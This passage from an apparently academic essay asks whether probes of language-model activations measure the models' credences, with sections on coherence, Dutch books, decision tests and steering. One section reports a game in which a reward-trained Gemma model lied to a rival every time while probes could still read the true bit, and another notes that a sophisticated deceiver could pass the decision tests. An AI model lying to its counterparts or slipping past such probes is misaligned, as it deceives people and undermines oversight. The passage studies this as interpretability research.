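Contrast-Consistent Search tries to find the model's knowledge by looking for consistency between "Yes" and "No". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that consistency isn't enough on its own. For any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe achieves the lowest possible loss if it returns that value for the "Yes" text and 1 minus it for the "No" text.

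The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express such a rule or that fitting would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt, then fitted 50 probes, differing only in their random starting weights, to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, while many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word.

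In a subtler version, the task was to sort texts by topic, and the prompt described the general outlook of a character called Alice. On texts about companies, almost half the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. Probes with the same data, layer and method thus predicted different things because of a random number. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that a probe with a low loss can still fail almost completely. Their linear probes for LLaMA reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004 but were only 53% to 56% accurate.

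These experiments are old, and newer models may represent some features more consistently. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested the method's stability in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The larger models gave more accurate and more consistent results, and instruction-tuned models were more stable. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". Scores then worsened only in the models that had represented the contrast well, which is what should happen if the probe depends on the negation.

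The statements in that study were harmful or harmless rather than true or false, so the results bear only indirectly on credence. One of its measures, the contradiction index, is also high when the probe is merely uncertain. If the probe returns $p$ for agreeing with a statement and $q$ for agreeing with its opposite, and each "No" score is 1 minus the "Yes" score, the index is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. It is 0.20 for outputs of 0.92 and 0.14, but 0.5 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, which are perfectly coherent.

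### Truth and the prescribed answer

Labels don't remove the ambiguity if they fit two descriptions. In the main experiments of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every trial, so a probe fitted only on those trials gets the same labels whichever one a researcher wants to measure. The two are always opposite with a rival, so a probe that ranks rival trials by truth with an AUROC of $a$ ranks them by prescribed answer with an AUROC of $1-a$.

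A version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward to play this game, lied to the rival every time. Probes fitted on ally trials ranked the rival trials by truth with an average AUROC of 0.006, but probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit could still be read from those activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost it. The second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the better choice of labels may not account for the whole improvement.

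An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B is even more similar to the case of probes A and B. One probe was fitted on the prompt being tested, and the other was fitted on a reference prompt and then kept fixed. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. Across 14 prompts, the AUROC of the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while that of the fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under two of the prompts, the model lied to rivals equally often, about 80% of the time, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Much of the apparent change in the model across prompts came from refitting the probe.

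Freezing a good probe doesn't always work. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Directions fitted on both kinds of trial in the original game scored as low as 0.282 in this version, although refitted probes reached 1.000.

### Changes to the language model

A frozen probe can also become unreliable when the language model changes. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that implanting beliefs by fine-tuning a model on invented documents can also make it treat unrelated made-up things as real. To measure this effect, they fitted truth probes on 1,600 ordinary statements before the fine-tuning and applied them unchanged afterwards.

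The frozen probes still sorted ordinary facts fairly well. With a generic system prompt, the average AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.893 in Qwen3-14B and from 0.984 to 0.950 in Llama-3.3-70B. The figures were 0.934 and 0.979 with grafting, the researchers' gentler method, which learns the change on the model as it was before post-training and then adds it to the finished model.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the numbers still mean the same thing. In Qwen3-14B, Nutter and colleagues compared the probe's outputs with the model's token probabilities, using statements and questions about whether people, companies and other things exist. These are the averages for "real" before and after ordinary fine-tuning:

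| | Real things, before | Real things, after | Made-up things, before | Made-up things, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 76% | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| Token probability | 91% | about 91% | 6% | about 60% |

Both measures show that the model separates real from made-up things less sharply, but they imply different changes in belief. Read as credences, the probe's outputs imply that the model has become less sure that Marie Curie existed. The token probabilities imply that it is as sure of her as before but has started to believe that Orrenhaus Labs, an invented company, exists. Both of the probe's averages moved to or towards 0.5, which could happen if fine-tuning shifted the activations away from the old truth direction, regardless of what the model now believes. Refitting the probe could correct for this, but the refitted probe might pick up a different feature, as some did in the secret-bit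 game.

### Different credences from the same preferences

A similar problem arises when philosophers infer credences from people's choices. In "Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief" (2000), Lyle Zynda criticized such inferences by showing that credences on a scale from 1 to 10 predict the same choices as ordinary credences from 0 to 1. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg developed the criticism in "Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory" (2011). If a theorist defines credences as the probabilities in the standard representation, the word may no longer refer to how confident anyone is.

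Zynda's two representations differ only in scale, and a formula converts one into the other. Probes A and B, however, can also rank statements differently. If a second new statement has $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, probe A ranks it below the first and probe B ranks it above.

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory is a closer parallel. Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.5 in rain, and values rain at +1 and no rain at −1. An observer can multiply her credence in each proposition by $1 + 0.2V$, where $V$ is the proposition's value to her, and replace that value with $V/(1+0.2V)$. Her credences in rain and no rain become 0.6 and 0.4, and the values become 0.83 and −1.25. Her expected value is still 0.6 × 0.83 − 0.4 × 1.25 = 0, and all her preferences stay the same.

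In Jeffrey's theory, no preference among propositions could be evidence for a degree of belief of 0.5 over one of 0.6. A disagreement between two probes is usually easier to resolve. A researcher can find statements on which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ and see which probe is wrong, or change one feature and see what the model does.

### What the disagreement might mean

If the model uses $x_1$ when it answers and bets, and never uses $x_2$, then we have more reason to think that probe A measures its credence, and the 0.60 is an accident of the training data. Checking which one the model uses is the most promising way to choose between probes because it depends on what happens inside the model and not on the labels. But the model might use $x_1$ to answer and $x_2$ to decide whether to look something up, which would give us some reason to accept either probe. Choosing the probe by its direction's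 influence on the answer may also lead us to the wrong one. In one version of the secret-bit game, the direction that tracked the truth better had less effect on the model's answers.

Treating the whole range from 0.60 to 0.88 as the model's imprecise credence has two problems. First, the range depends on which probes are allowed to count. If every pair of weights that fits the training data counts, the range covers everything between 0 and 1. Second, an imprecise credence should become more precise when the believer gets more evidence, but this range can narrow when only the researcher does. Adding a few labelled statements on which the two features differ could shrink it almost to a point, although the model would have learned nothing.

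Another possibility is that probes are noisy measures of a single quantity. The good transfer from equations to cities supports this. Bao and colleagues also found that probes fitted on simple facts were generally better at ranking right answers to *MMLU*, a broad set of exam questions, than probes fitted on *MMLU* itself. If so, averaging should help. The average of A's and B's scores is 0.77. But averaging wouldn't remove the errors on negated sentences, because they are systematic. If most of the probes read the direction that flips with negation, the average will be high for false negated sentences and low for true ones.

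Researchers could test the idea of a single quantity without knowing the quantity. If four probes all measure it with independent errors, the correlations between their outputs should satisfy

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

For example, if the four probes correlate with the common quantity at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, each product is about 0.30. Clearly unequal products would show that the probes share more than one source of variation. Equal products would be consistent with a single common quantity, but that quantity might be truth or familiarity rather than the model's confidence.

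Finally, there may be no fact about which number is the model's credence. It is too early to say this about A and B while an experiment could still tell them apart. It would be more plausible if both features affected the model's behaviour, in different situations, and no single credence explained all of that behaviour. The answer could also vary with the statement. Many probes may agree that the model is nearly certain that Paris is in France. But the model may have no settled degree of belief about an equation with three operations, where Poulis and colleagues found the activations for true and false versions thoroughly mixed.

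## Whether the numbers obey the probability axioms

If two probes return different numbers for the same statement, at most one can be the model's credence in it. A single probe's numbers can also conflict. If a probe returns 0.7 for "Oslo is in Norway" and 0.5 for "Oslo is not in Norway", the two numbers can't both be the credences of a coherent believer.

Coherent credences meet these conditions, among others:

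1. The credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1.
2. The credence in "P and Q" is no higher than the credence in P or the credence in Q, and no lower than their sum minus 1.
3. The credence in "P or Q" is the credence in P plus the credence in Q, minus the credence in "P and Q".
4. Statements that are true in exactly the same circumstances get the same credence.

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 that tomorrow will be warm and 0.6 that it will be rainy. Her credence that it will be warm and rainy must then lie between 0.3 and 0.6. If it is 0.4, her credence that it will be rainy but not warm must be 0.2, and her credence that it will be warm or rainy must be 0.9.

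On the fourth condition, Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a probe gave very different values to "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we wouldn't know what the model really believed. But these sentences aren't quite equivalent, because the second would also be true if the numbers were equal. A coherent believer could therefore be slightly surer of the second than of the first, though not the other way round.

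### A guaranteed loss

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in P and 0.5 in not-P, and will buy or sell any bet at its expected value according to her credences. She pays £0.70 for a bet that returns £1 if P is true, and £0.50 for a bet that returns £1 if P is false. Exactly one of the bets wins, so she pays £1.20 and gets back £1.00. If her credences added up to 0.8 instead, a bookmaker could buy both bets from her for £0.80 and collect £1.00.

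Breaking the rule for "and" is just as costly. Suppose her credence is 0.5 in "P and Q" but only 0.3 in P. The bookmaker sells her a £1 bet on "P and Q" for £0.50 and buys a £1 bet on P from her for £0.30. She is £0.20 down, and she can't win it back, because whenever her bet on "P and Q" pays £1, she owes the bookmaker £1 on P.

This is de Finetti's argument for coherence, and it is less compelling for a language model, which may not care about losing money. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues that replaces the money with accuracy. For any incoherent forecast and any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, some coherent forecast gets a lower penalty however things turn out. Under the Brier score, the forecast that beats 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6 and 0.4:

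| | Penalty for 0.7 and 0.5 | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| P is true | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| P is false | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The theorem gives anyone who wants accurate numbers, including an outside observer, a reason to make them coherent. So it doesn't help to show that coherent probe scores are the model's credences.

### Measuring the distance from coherence

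We can't expect any real believer to be perfectly coherent, because that would require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. People also break much simpler rules. In "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda to a group of students. About 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. It would be odd to conclude that these students had no degrees of belief. Small violations also lose little money. Someone with credences of 0.71 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation loses only a penny on each pair of £1 bets.

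It is therefore more useful to measure how far a set of numbers is from being coherent, which Hess and Levine do by finding the distance to the nearest coherent set. If distance is measured by the sum of squared differences, the nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.5 is again 0.6 and 0.4, which reduces each number by half of the excess over 1. The sum is then 0.02, half of the first term of the CCS loss for the same pair, $(0.7 + 0.5 - 1)^2 = 0.04$.

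The choice of measure matters most near 0 and 1. The pairs (0.55, 0.55) and (0.99, 0.11) both add up to 1.10, so they are equally incoherent when measured by squared differences. Hess and Levine also consider a measure based on log loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. Lowering 0.55 to 0.50 changes the odds only from about 1.2 to 1, while lowering 0.99 to 0.94 cuts them from 99 to about 16.

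### Graded belief stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tests coherence in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. It mainly examines how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo may then be more fragile than its belief about Paris.

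The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed that a belief is stable if it stays sufficiently probable given any proposition that the believer doesn't disbelieve. The paper turns this into a matter of degree. The graded stability of a belief $P$ is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

where $t$ is the paper's threshold for belief and $x$ runs over the other statements that its three-class probe labels "true" or "neither". For Llama-3.1-8B and cities, there were 629 beliefs, each paired with 1,212 other statements. A belief that stays above the threshold for 1,091 of those statements has a stability of 0.90.

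To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the researchers ran the sentence "Given x, P." through the model and applied a second probe, fitted on 6,750 sentences of this form. Each of those sentences took the label of $P$ if $x$ was "true" or "neither", and the label "neither" if $x$ was "false". The researchers used the second probe's "true" score as the conditional probability.

Beliefs about cities were the most stable. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. A belief's probe score explained less than half of the variation in its stability. After the researchers allowed for that score, the same beliefs still tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. The correlation was positive for 99.0% of pairs of models, although the median in each subject was only 0.23 to 0.31. The researchers caution that every model received the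 same statements and the same kind of probe, so features of the statements or the measurement could explain this pattern.

### How coherent the scores were

For each pair, the researchers checked whether the scores for $P$, $x$ and "Given x, P" could all come from one probability distribution. Under the labelling rule, "Given x, P" is true only if $P$ is true and $x$ isn't false, so its "true" score should be no higher than $P$'s. Three similar limits apply to its "false" and "neither" scores. At most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four limits in any combination of model and subject.

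This is less serious than it sounds, because even small differences count as violations. If $P$ has a "false" score of 0.01, a "false" score of 0.02 for "Given x, P" is enough to break a limit. The researchers also measured how much the nine scores for each pair (three for each sentence) would have to change to become coherent. The typical root-mean-square adjustment was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

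These distances are fairly small, but they aren't strong evidence that the models' beliefs are coherent. An average over nine scores can hide larger errors. With an adjustment of 0.062, two scores could each be wrong by 0.13 while the other seven were right. A probe could also come close to coherence by ignoring "Given x" and repeating its scores for $P$. If $P$ scored 0.97 for "true", 0.02 for "false" and 0.01 for "neither", and $x$ scored 0.03 for "false", the repeated scores would break only one limit, by 0.02.

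The test also checks only one pair at a time. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 that a town is in Norway, 0.5 that it is in Sweden and 0.5 that it is in Denmark. Any two of these credences are coherent, because they add up to 1. The three together are incoherent, because they add up to 1.5. Someone who bought a £1 bet on each claim at those prices would pay £1.50 and get back at most £1.

The four limits also cast some doubt on what graded stability measures. Together they imply that the "true" score for "Given x, P" can be lower than that of $P$ by at most the "false" score of $x$. If $P$ scores 0.95 and $x$ has a "false" score of 0.03, "Given x, P" must score at least 0.92, far above the thresholds for cities, which were all close to 0.5. A score of 0.4 would be incoherent. So when a confident belief has low stability, the cause is mostly incoherence, either in the model or in the probe's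 readings. We should expect this with these statements, because learning that Surat is in India gives nobody a reason to doubt that Vancouver is in Canada.

A second estimation method more directly violated the condition that equivalent sentences get the same probability. The researchers probed sentences of the form "x and P" and calculated the conditional probability from the results. "P and x" gave different estimates, so they had to use one order throughout. The two methods ranked beliefs similarly, but the second gave stabilities much closer to 1, so the researchers trust the ranking of the stabilities more than their size.

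### Stability under challenge

Graded stability seems to be related to how models behave. The researchers paired beliefs that had almost the same probe score but different stabilities. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times, for example by asking it to double-check. After each challenge, they recorded how much the probability of the original answer changed in either direction.

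The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The median difference was small, at 1.1 percentage points per challenge for cities, 2.6 for medicines and 2.2 for word meanings. The 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. The combinations share models and statements, so they aren't 36 independent confirmations. An obscure drug name might also produce this pattern, by making a model's beliefs less stable and disrupting the probe's reading of a long conditional sentence.

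If the result holds up, two statements with the same probe score can differ in how firmly the model holds them. The score could still be a credence, because the statements could have the same credence but different amounts of evidence behind them, as with the well-tested coin and the untested one.

### Moderate coherence

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. They applied linear probes to ordinary activations and also to single attention heads, the units within a layer's attention mechanism that each move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes fitted on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate; the study measured it with calibrated probes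 and by applying probes across datasets.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly says that a state is a belief if it plays enough of a belief's causal role. Moderate coherence may well be enough for that conclusion, but it is less adequate for reading off degrees of belief. Suppose a probe returns 0.9 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation. The statement is more likely than not on either output, so it is reasonable to say that the model believes it. But the model's credence could be read as 0.9 from the first output, 0.7 from the second, or 0.8 from the nearest coherent pair.

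### Coherence that comes from the probe

Some scores are coherent only because of how the probe computes them. A three-class probe rescales its outputs to add up to 1, and would do so even for a model with random weights. CCS does something similar when it averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. It turns raw outputs of 0.7 and 0.5 into 0.6 for "Yes", which leaves 0.4 for "No". This is the coherent pair nearest to the raw outputs, and it hides the fact that they added up to 1.2. A fair test has to use the raw scores of sentences run through the model separately.

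If the loss used to fit a probe penalizes incoherence, as the CCS loss does for negations, the probe's coherence on sentences of the same kind partly reflects that penalty. Fitting a probe using only negations and then testing it on conjunctions would be more informative.

A probe that returns 0.5 for everything passes the negation test but fails a test on conjunctions. It gives 0.5 to "P and Q" and 0.5 to "P and not Q". These scores should add up to its score for P, which is 0.5, but they add up to 1.

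### Other coherent quantities

Even a probe that genuinely passed every such test might be measuring something other than the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties have the same structure as belief, such as being believed by most Westerners.

Majority opinion can be incoherent. Suppose Ann believes both P and Q, Bob believes only P, and Carol believes only Q. Two of the three believe P and two believe Q, but only Ann believes "P and Q". The shares of people who believe each statement, 2/3 for P, 2/3 for Q and 1/3 for "P and Q", are coherent. Such shares always obey the probability axioms if each person is consistent and has an opinion on every statement, because an average of consistent sets of opinions is a probability distribution.

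A probe that measured how widely people believe a claim could therefore be as coherent as one that measured the model's credence. The two probes would differ on a popular misconception that the model knows to be false, but no coherence test would show which one measured credence. A probe that measured the opinions of a consistent character in the prompt, such as Alice in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, could be just as coherent.

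Coherence rules out some explanations of a probe's scores, such as the familiarity of the words, which would raise the scores of a statement and its negation together. A probe whose raw scores stay coherent across negations, conjunctions and rewordings is probably responding to what the sentences mean, but it could be tracking truth, popular opinion or the model's own credence.

### What incoherent scores show

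A probe's scores can be incoherent even when the model is perfectly coherent and the probe is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a probe works well on affirmative sentences and less well on negated ones. Of 2,000 affirmative statements, it scores 1,000 at 0.9, and 900 of those are true. It scores the other 1,000 at 0.1, and 100 of those are true.

The probe reads negations less reliably, so it gives the same score of 0.3 to the negations of 750 statements that scored 0.9 and 250 that scored 0.1. If the misreadings are unrelated to the facts, 75 of the first group of negations and 225 of the second are true. That is 300 out of 1,000, so 0.3 is also calibrated. But for 750 statements, the probe gives 0.9 to the statement and 0.3 to its negation, which add up to 1.2. Each score is a good estimate for someone who sees only the activation it came from, but the two don't have to add up to 1 because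 they are based on different evidence.

Features of the language model other than its credences may also make the scores incoherent. Qwen3-0.6B mostly answered "YES" to both a question and its negation, apparently because of a bias towards the word. A model may also not have finished evaluating a complicated sentence by the layer that the probe reads. In these cases, a better probe or a different layer might give coherent scores.

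If the model's credences are incoherent, however, an accurate probe should return incoherent scores, and correcting them would hide the incoherence. A researcher could check by offering bets to a model that tries to win money. Suppose the probe returns 0.7 for P and 0.5 for not-P, and the model pays £0.65 for a £1 bet on P and, in a separate conversation, £0.45 for a £1 bet on not-P. It has then paid £1.10 for two bets that together return exactly £1, which would be good evidence that the model's own credences are incoherent.

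## Whether the number guides the model's decisions

Bets can reveal incoherent credences because a credence and the payoffs together determine which bets are worth taking. The same goes for other decisions. Suppose a model has to decide whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Failing to test a sick patient (a miss) costs $r$ times as much as testing a healthy one (a false alarm). If the model's credence that the patient is sick is $c$, testing has an expected cost of $1-c$ and not testing has an expected cost of $rc$. It should therefore test if

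$$rc > 1-c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/3. A model with a credence of 0.4 should test, because the expected loss is 0.6 if it tests and 0.8 if it doesn't. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2 and the same model should not test.

A researcher can therefore narrow down a model's credence by varying the costs. A model that tests when $r$ is 2 but not when $r$ is 1 has a credence between 1/3 and 1/2, provided that the stated costs are the only ones that affect its decision. If a probe returns 0.83 for this patient, that number is not the credence that guided the decision.

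### Two tests for a reported probability

Yamin and colleagues test reported probabilities without assuming they know what a model cares about. They ask whether a near-rational agent could have the reported probability as its real credence and still act as the model does. Such an agent favours actions with higher expected utility, but it may choose partly at random or be reluctant to depart from a default. The test lets the value of an action depend on whether the patient is sick, but not directly on the symptoms. Otherwise anyone could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model likes treating people with those symptoms.

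Every agent of this kind passes two tests:

- **Sufficiency:** among cases with the same reported probability, the action carries no further information about the outcome.
- **Monotonicity:** as the reported probability rises, choices shift towards the actions that are worth more if the patient is sick.

Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of disease for each of 200 patients and diagnoses the disease in 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 are sick but only 20 of the others are, the model fails the sufficiency test because its decisions drew on information missing from the reported probability.

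For monotonicity, let $d_a$ be how much more action $a$ is worth when the patient is sick than when the patient is healthy, and let $q_a(p)$ be the probability of choosing $a$ when the report is $p$. The sum

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

must not fall as $p$ rises. With two actions, this means only that a model can't become less likely to treat as its reported probability of disease goes up. With more actions, the researchers search for any values of $d_a$, not all equal, that keep the sum from falling.

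An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, because its actions carry no information. Passing both tests means that some near-rational agent with the reported credences could have produced the same data. Yamin and colleagues say that passing both is closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

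The tests covered four diagnostic tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used cases generated from an expert's probabilistic models of fever and crying in children. The four models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model was given 200 cases per task, five times each. It gave a probability in one conversation and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer in another, so that the stated number could not influence the decision.

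All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, and recalibrating the reports didn't help. The failures were often small. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% to 6% for the other three. On monotonicity, nine combinations showed a clear rise, six were compatible with a flat or rising relation, and one, Llama on fever, violated the requirement.

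The models also broke a rule of probability. The probability of disease should equal the average of its probabilities given each possible value of another fact about the patient, weighted by how likely each value is. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so numbers that break the rule can still be a fairly good guide to action.

A model can have credences and still fail the sufficiency test, because noise in its reports is enough to cause a failure. Suppose a model's credence is 0.2 for some patients and 0.4 for others, but it sometimes writes 0.3 for both. Among the patients with a report of 0.3, it will more often diagnose those for whom its credence was 0.4. If its credences are at all informative, those patients will also be sick more often than the others.

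### An exact probe passes the sufficiency test

Yamin and colleagues designed their tests for a model's outputs, but the tests apply equally to probe scores. The following argument, which is not theirs, shows that the sufficiency test can't establish that a probe score is a credence.

Let $h$ be an activation and $a$ the model's action. Suppose a probe returns the exact probability that a statement is true given the activation, $q = P(\text{true} \mid h)$. Suppose also that the activation carries all the outcome-relevant information behind the action, so that someone who knows $h$ learns nothing more about the truth from seeing $a$. Then

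$$P(\text{true} \mid q, a) = E\big[P(\text{true} \mid h, a) \mid q, a\big] = E\big[P(\text{true} \mid h) \mid q, a\big] = q$$

The first step averages over the activations that go with that score and action. The second uses the assumption about $h$, and the third uses the definition of $q$. The action drops out, so the probe passes regardless of how the model chooses or whether it has credences.

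In the misconceptions example, the model had a credence of 0.95 in every claim and would risk £15 to win £1 on each, but the probe returned 0.20 for the misconceptions and 0.97 for the ordinary claims. Within each group, the model's action gave no information about which claims were true, so the probe passes the sufficiency test. A probe that returned the model's actual credence of 0.95 for all 1,000 claims would also pass.

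A monotonicity test can do better. Suppose we add 100 claims about which the model is undecided, half of them true. The exact probe returns 0.50 for these, and the model declines the bet, which is worth −£7 to it. As the score rises from 0.20 to 0.50 to 0.97, the model's acceptance rate goes from 100% to 0% and back to 100%. No near-rational agent with those credences would do this, so the exact probe fails. The faithful probe, which returns 0.50 and 0.95, passes. Without the undecided claims, the exact probe would pass too, because the model would accept every bet.

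Neither test can determine the scale, because squaring every score would keep equal scores equal and preserve their order, leaving both verdicts unchanged. A probe that returned 0.49 whenever the model's credence was 0.7 could therefore pass both tests. Determining which number is the model's credence requires decisions with known payoffs. Because truth and belief usually go together, even a score that rises with the model's choices may only be correlated with the state that produces them. Ruling this out requires changing that state.

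### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses known payoffs on a large scale, with nine models and three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment led to the higher average result. The researchers used 500 cases of each kind and collected 16 outputs per case. Three were probability judgments, given as a number, a verbal rating and a range, and the other 13 were decisions.

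Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the model was told in the first version to act if the probability was at least 1/3, in the second that a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm, and in the third that it could take a bet that gained 2 points or lost 1. All three have a threshold of 1/3 for an agent that cares only about the stated payoffs. The other sets had thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

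The study then tried to explain all 16 outputs for a case by a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For each decision $j$, it assumed that

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $\beta_j$ above zero, so that a higher $z$ always makes acting more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of $z$ are $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$. If $\alpha_j$ is 1.4 and $\beta_j$ is 2, that happens at $z = 0.33$. The scale of $z$ comes from the stated probabilities, which are assumed to equal $z$ on average.

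For the most capable models, inferring $z$ from the probability judgments alone was enough to predict the decisions, and inferring it from the decisions was enough to predict the judgments. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number per case brought no detectable improvement. The predictions also held up for kinds of question and ways of presenting a decision that were not used in the fitting.

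Weaker models were less predictable, and their thresholds depended on how a decision was described. They often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't described as a bet. This could be a kind of risk aversion, or they may have followed the instructions loosely. Either way, credences inferred from bets alone would be too low.

Combining many outputs also seems to remove much of the noise in single reports. Once the researchers knew $z$, the decisions of highly capable models carried little further information about the outcome. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Yamin and colleagues, because the tasks and the measure differ. But the results fit the idea that noisy reports caused some of the earlier failures.

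For an interpretationist, $z$ is already a good candidate for the model's credence. But the researchers didn't read the model's activations, so the study doesn't show whether any internal state corresponds to $z$. It still gives probes a target that doesn't depend on an answer key. A probe that measures credence should return roughly $z$ for each case, including those the model gets wrong.

A probe that reads the activation before the model starts reasoning could miss much of what determines the decision. In two models, the researchers sampled several passages of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage came before.

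### Steering the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's activations would change its decisions. The models answered multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain. In GPT-4o, the calibrated probability of the answer chosen in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

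The steering experiment used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are accessible. For each question, the researchers computed a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. They averaged the activations for 25 questions with high margins, subtracted the average for 25 with low margins, and added multiples of the difference to the activations for 500 other questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as we would expect if it was now answering questions it had been right to avoid.

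Gemma had correctly answered all 50 questions used to build the steering vector, so the vector can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. This avoids the objection to truth labels, but it also means the result doesn't directly support reading a truth probe's score as a credence.

The vector may also partly encode a readiness to answer rather than confidence, because the margin used to build it includes the probability of abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the two with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how confidence leads to abstention. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. Shifting probability from abstaining to the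 answers is therefore nearly the same as changing the decision, and finding that the shift explains the decision doesn't show that Gemma became surer of any answer.

In a separate part of the study, the researchers told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence and varied that level from 0 to 100%. Abstention depended on both the stated level and the model's confidence, as expected if the models compare the two. Gemma did this reliably only under some wordings. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that worked best.

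### Steering retractions

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* comes closer to testing truth probes, because it steers with truth labels. The researchers collected wrong answers that a model should have recognized as wrong. For instance, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, although it gives a different birthplace when asked directly. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters spontaneously retracted at most about a quarter of these answers. The probe that helped predict retractions was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

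The researchers steered the models at the last token of each answer, using the difference between the average activations after correct and incorrect answers to other questions. Pushing towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero.

Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing, since a model that stops after its answer can't retract it. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B stopped straight after its answer 74% of the time without steering, 0.2% when pushed towards "incorrect" and 99% when pushed towards "correct". The researchers therefore added the word "is" after the answer to force the model to continue. Llama then retracted 57% of its wrong answers without steering, 97% when pushed towards "incorrect" and 32% when pushed towards "correct", so the vector affects more than whether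 the model stops.

About half of the answers that Llama retracted under the push towards "incorrect" were right. Llama may have come to doubt everything it said, or it may have become more likely to retract answers. The same ambiguity affects Mendozza and Søgaard's finding that steering along truth directions changed behaviour, and Miao and Ungar's control over stated confidence.

### A signal that didn't correct errors

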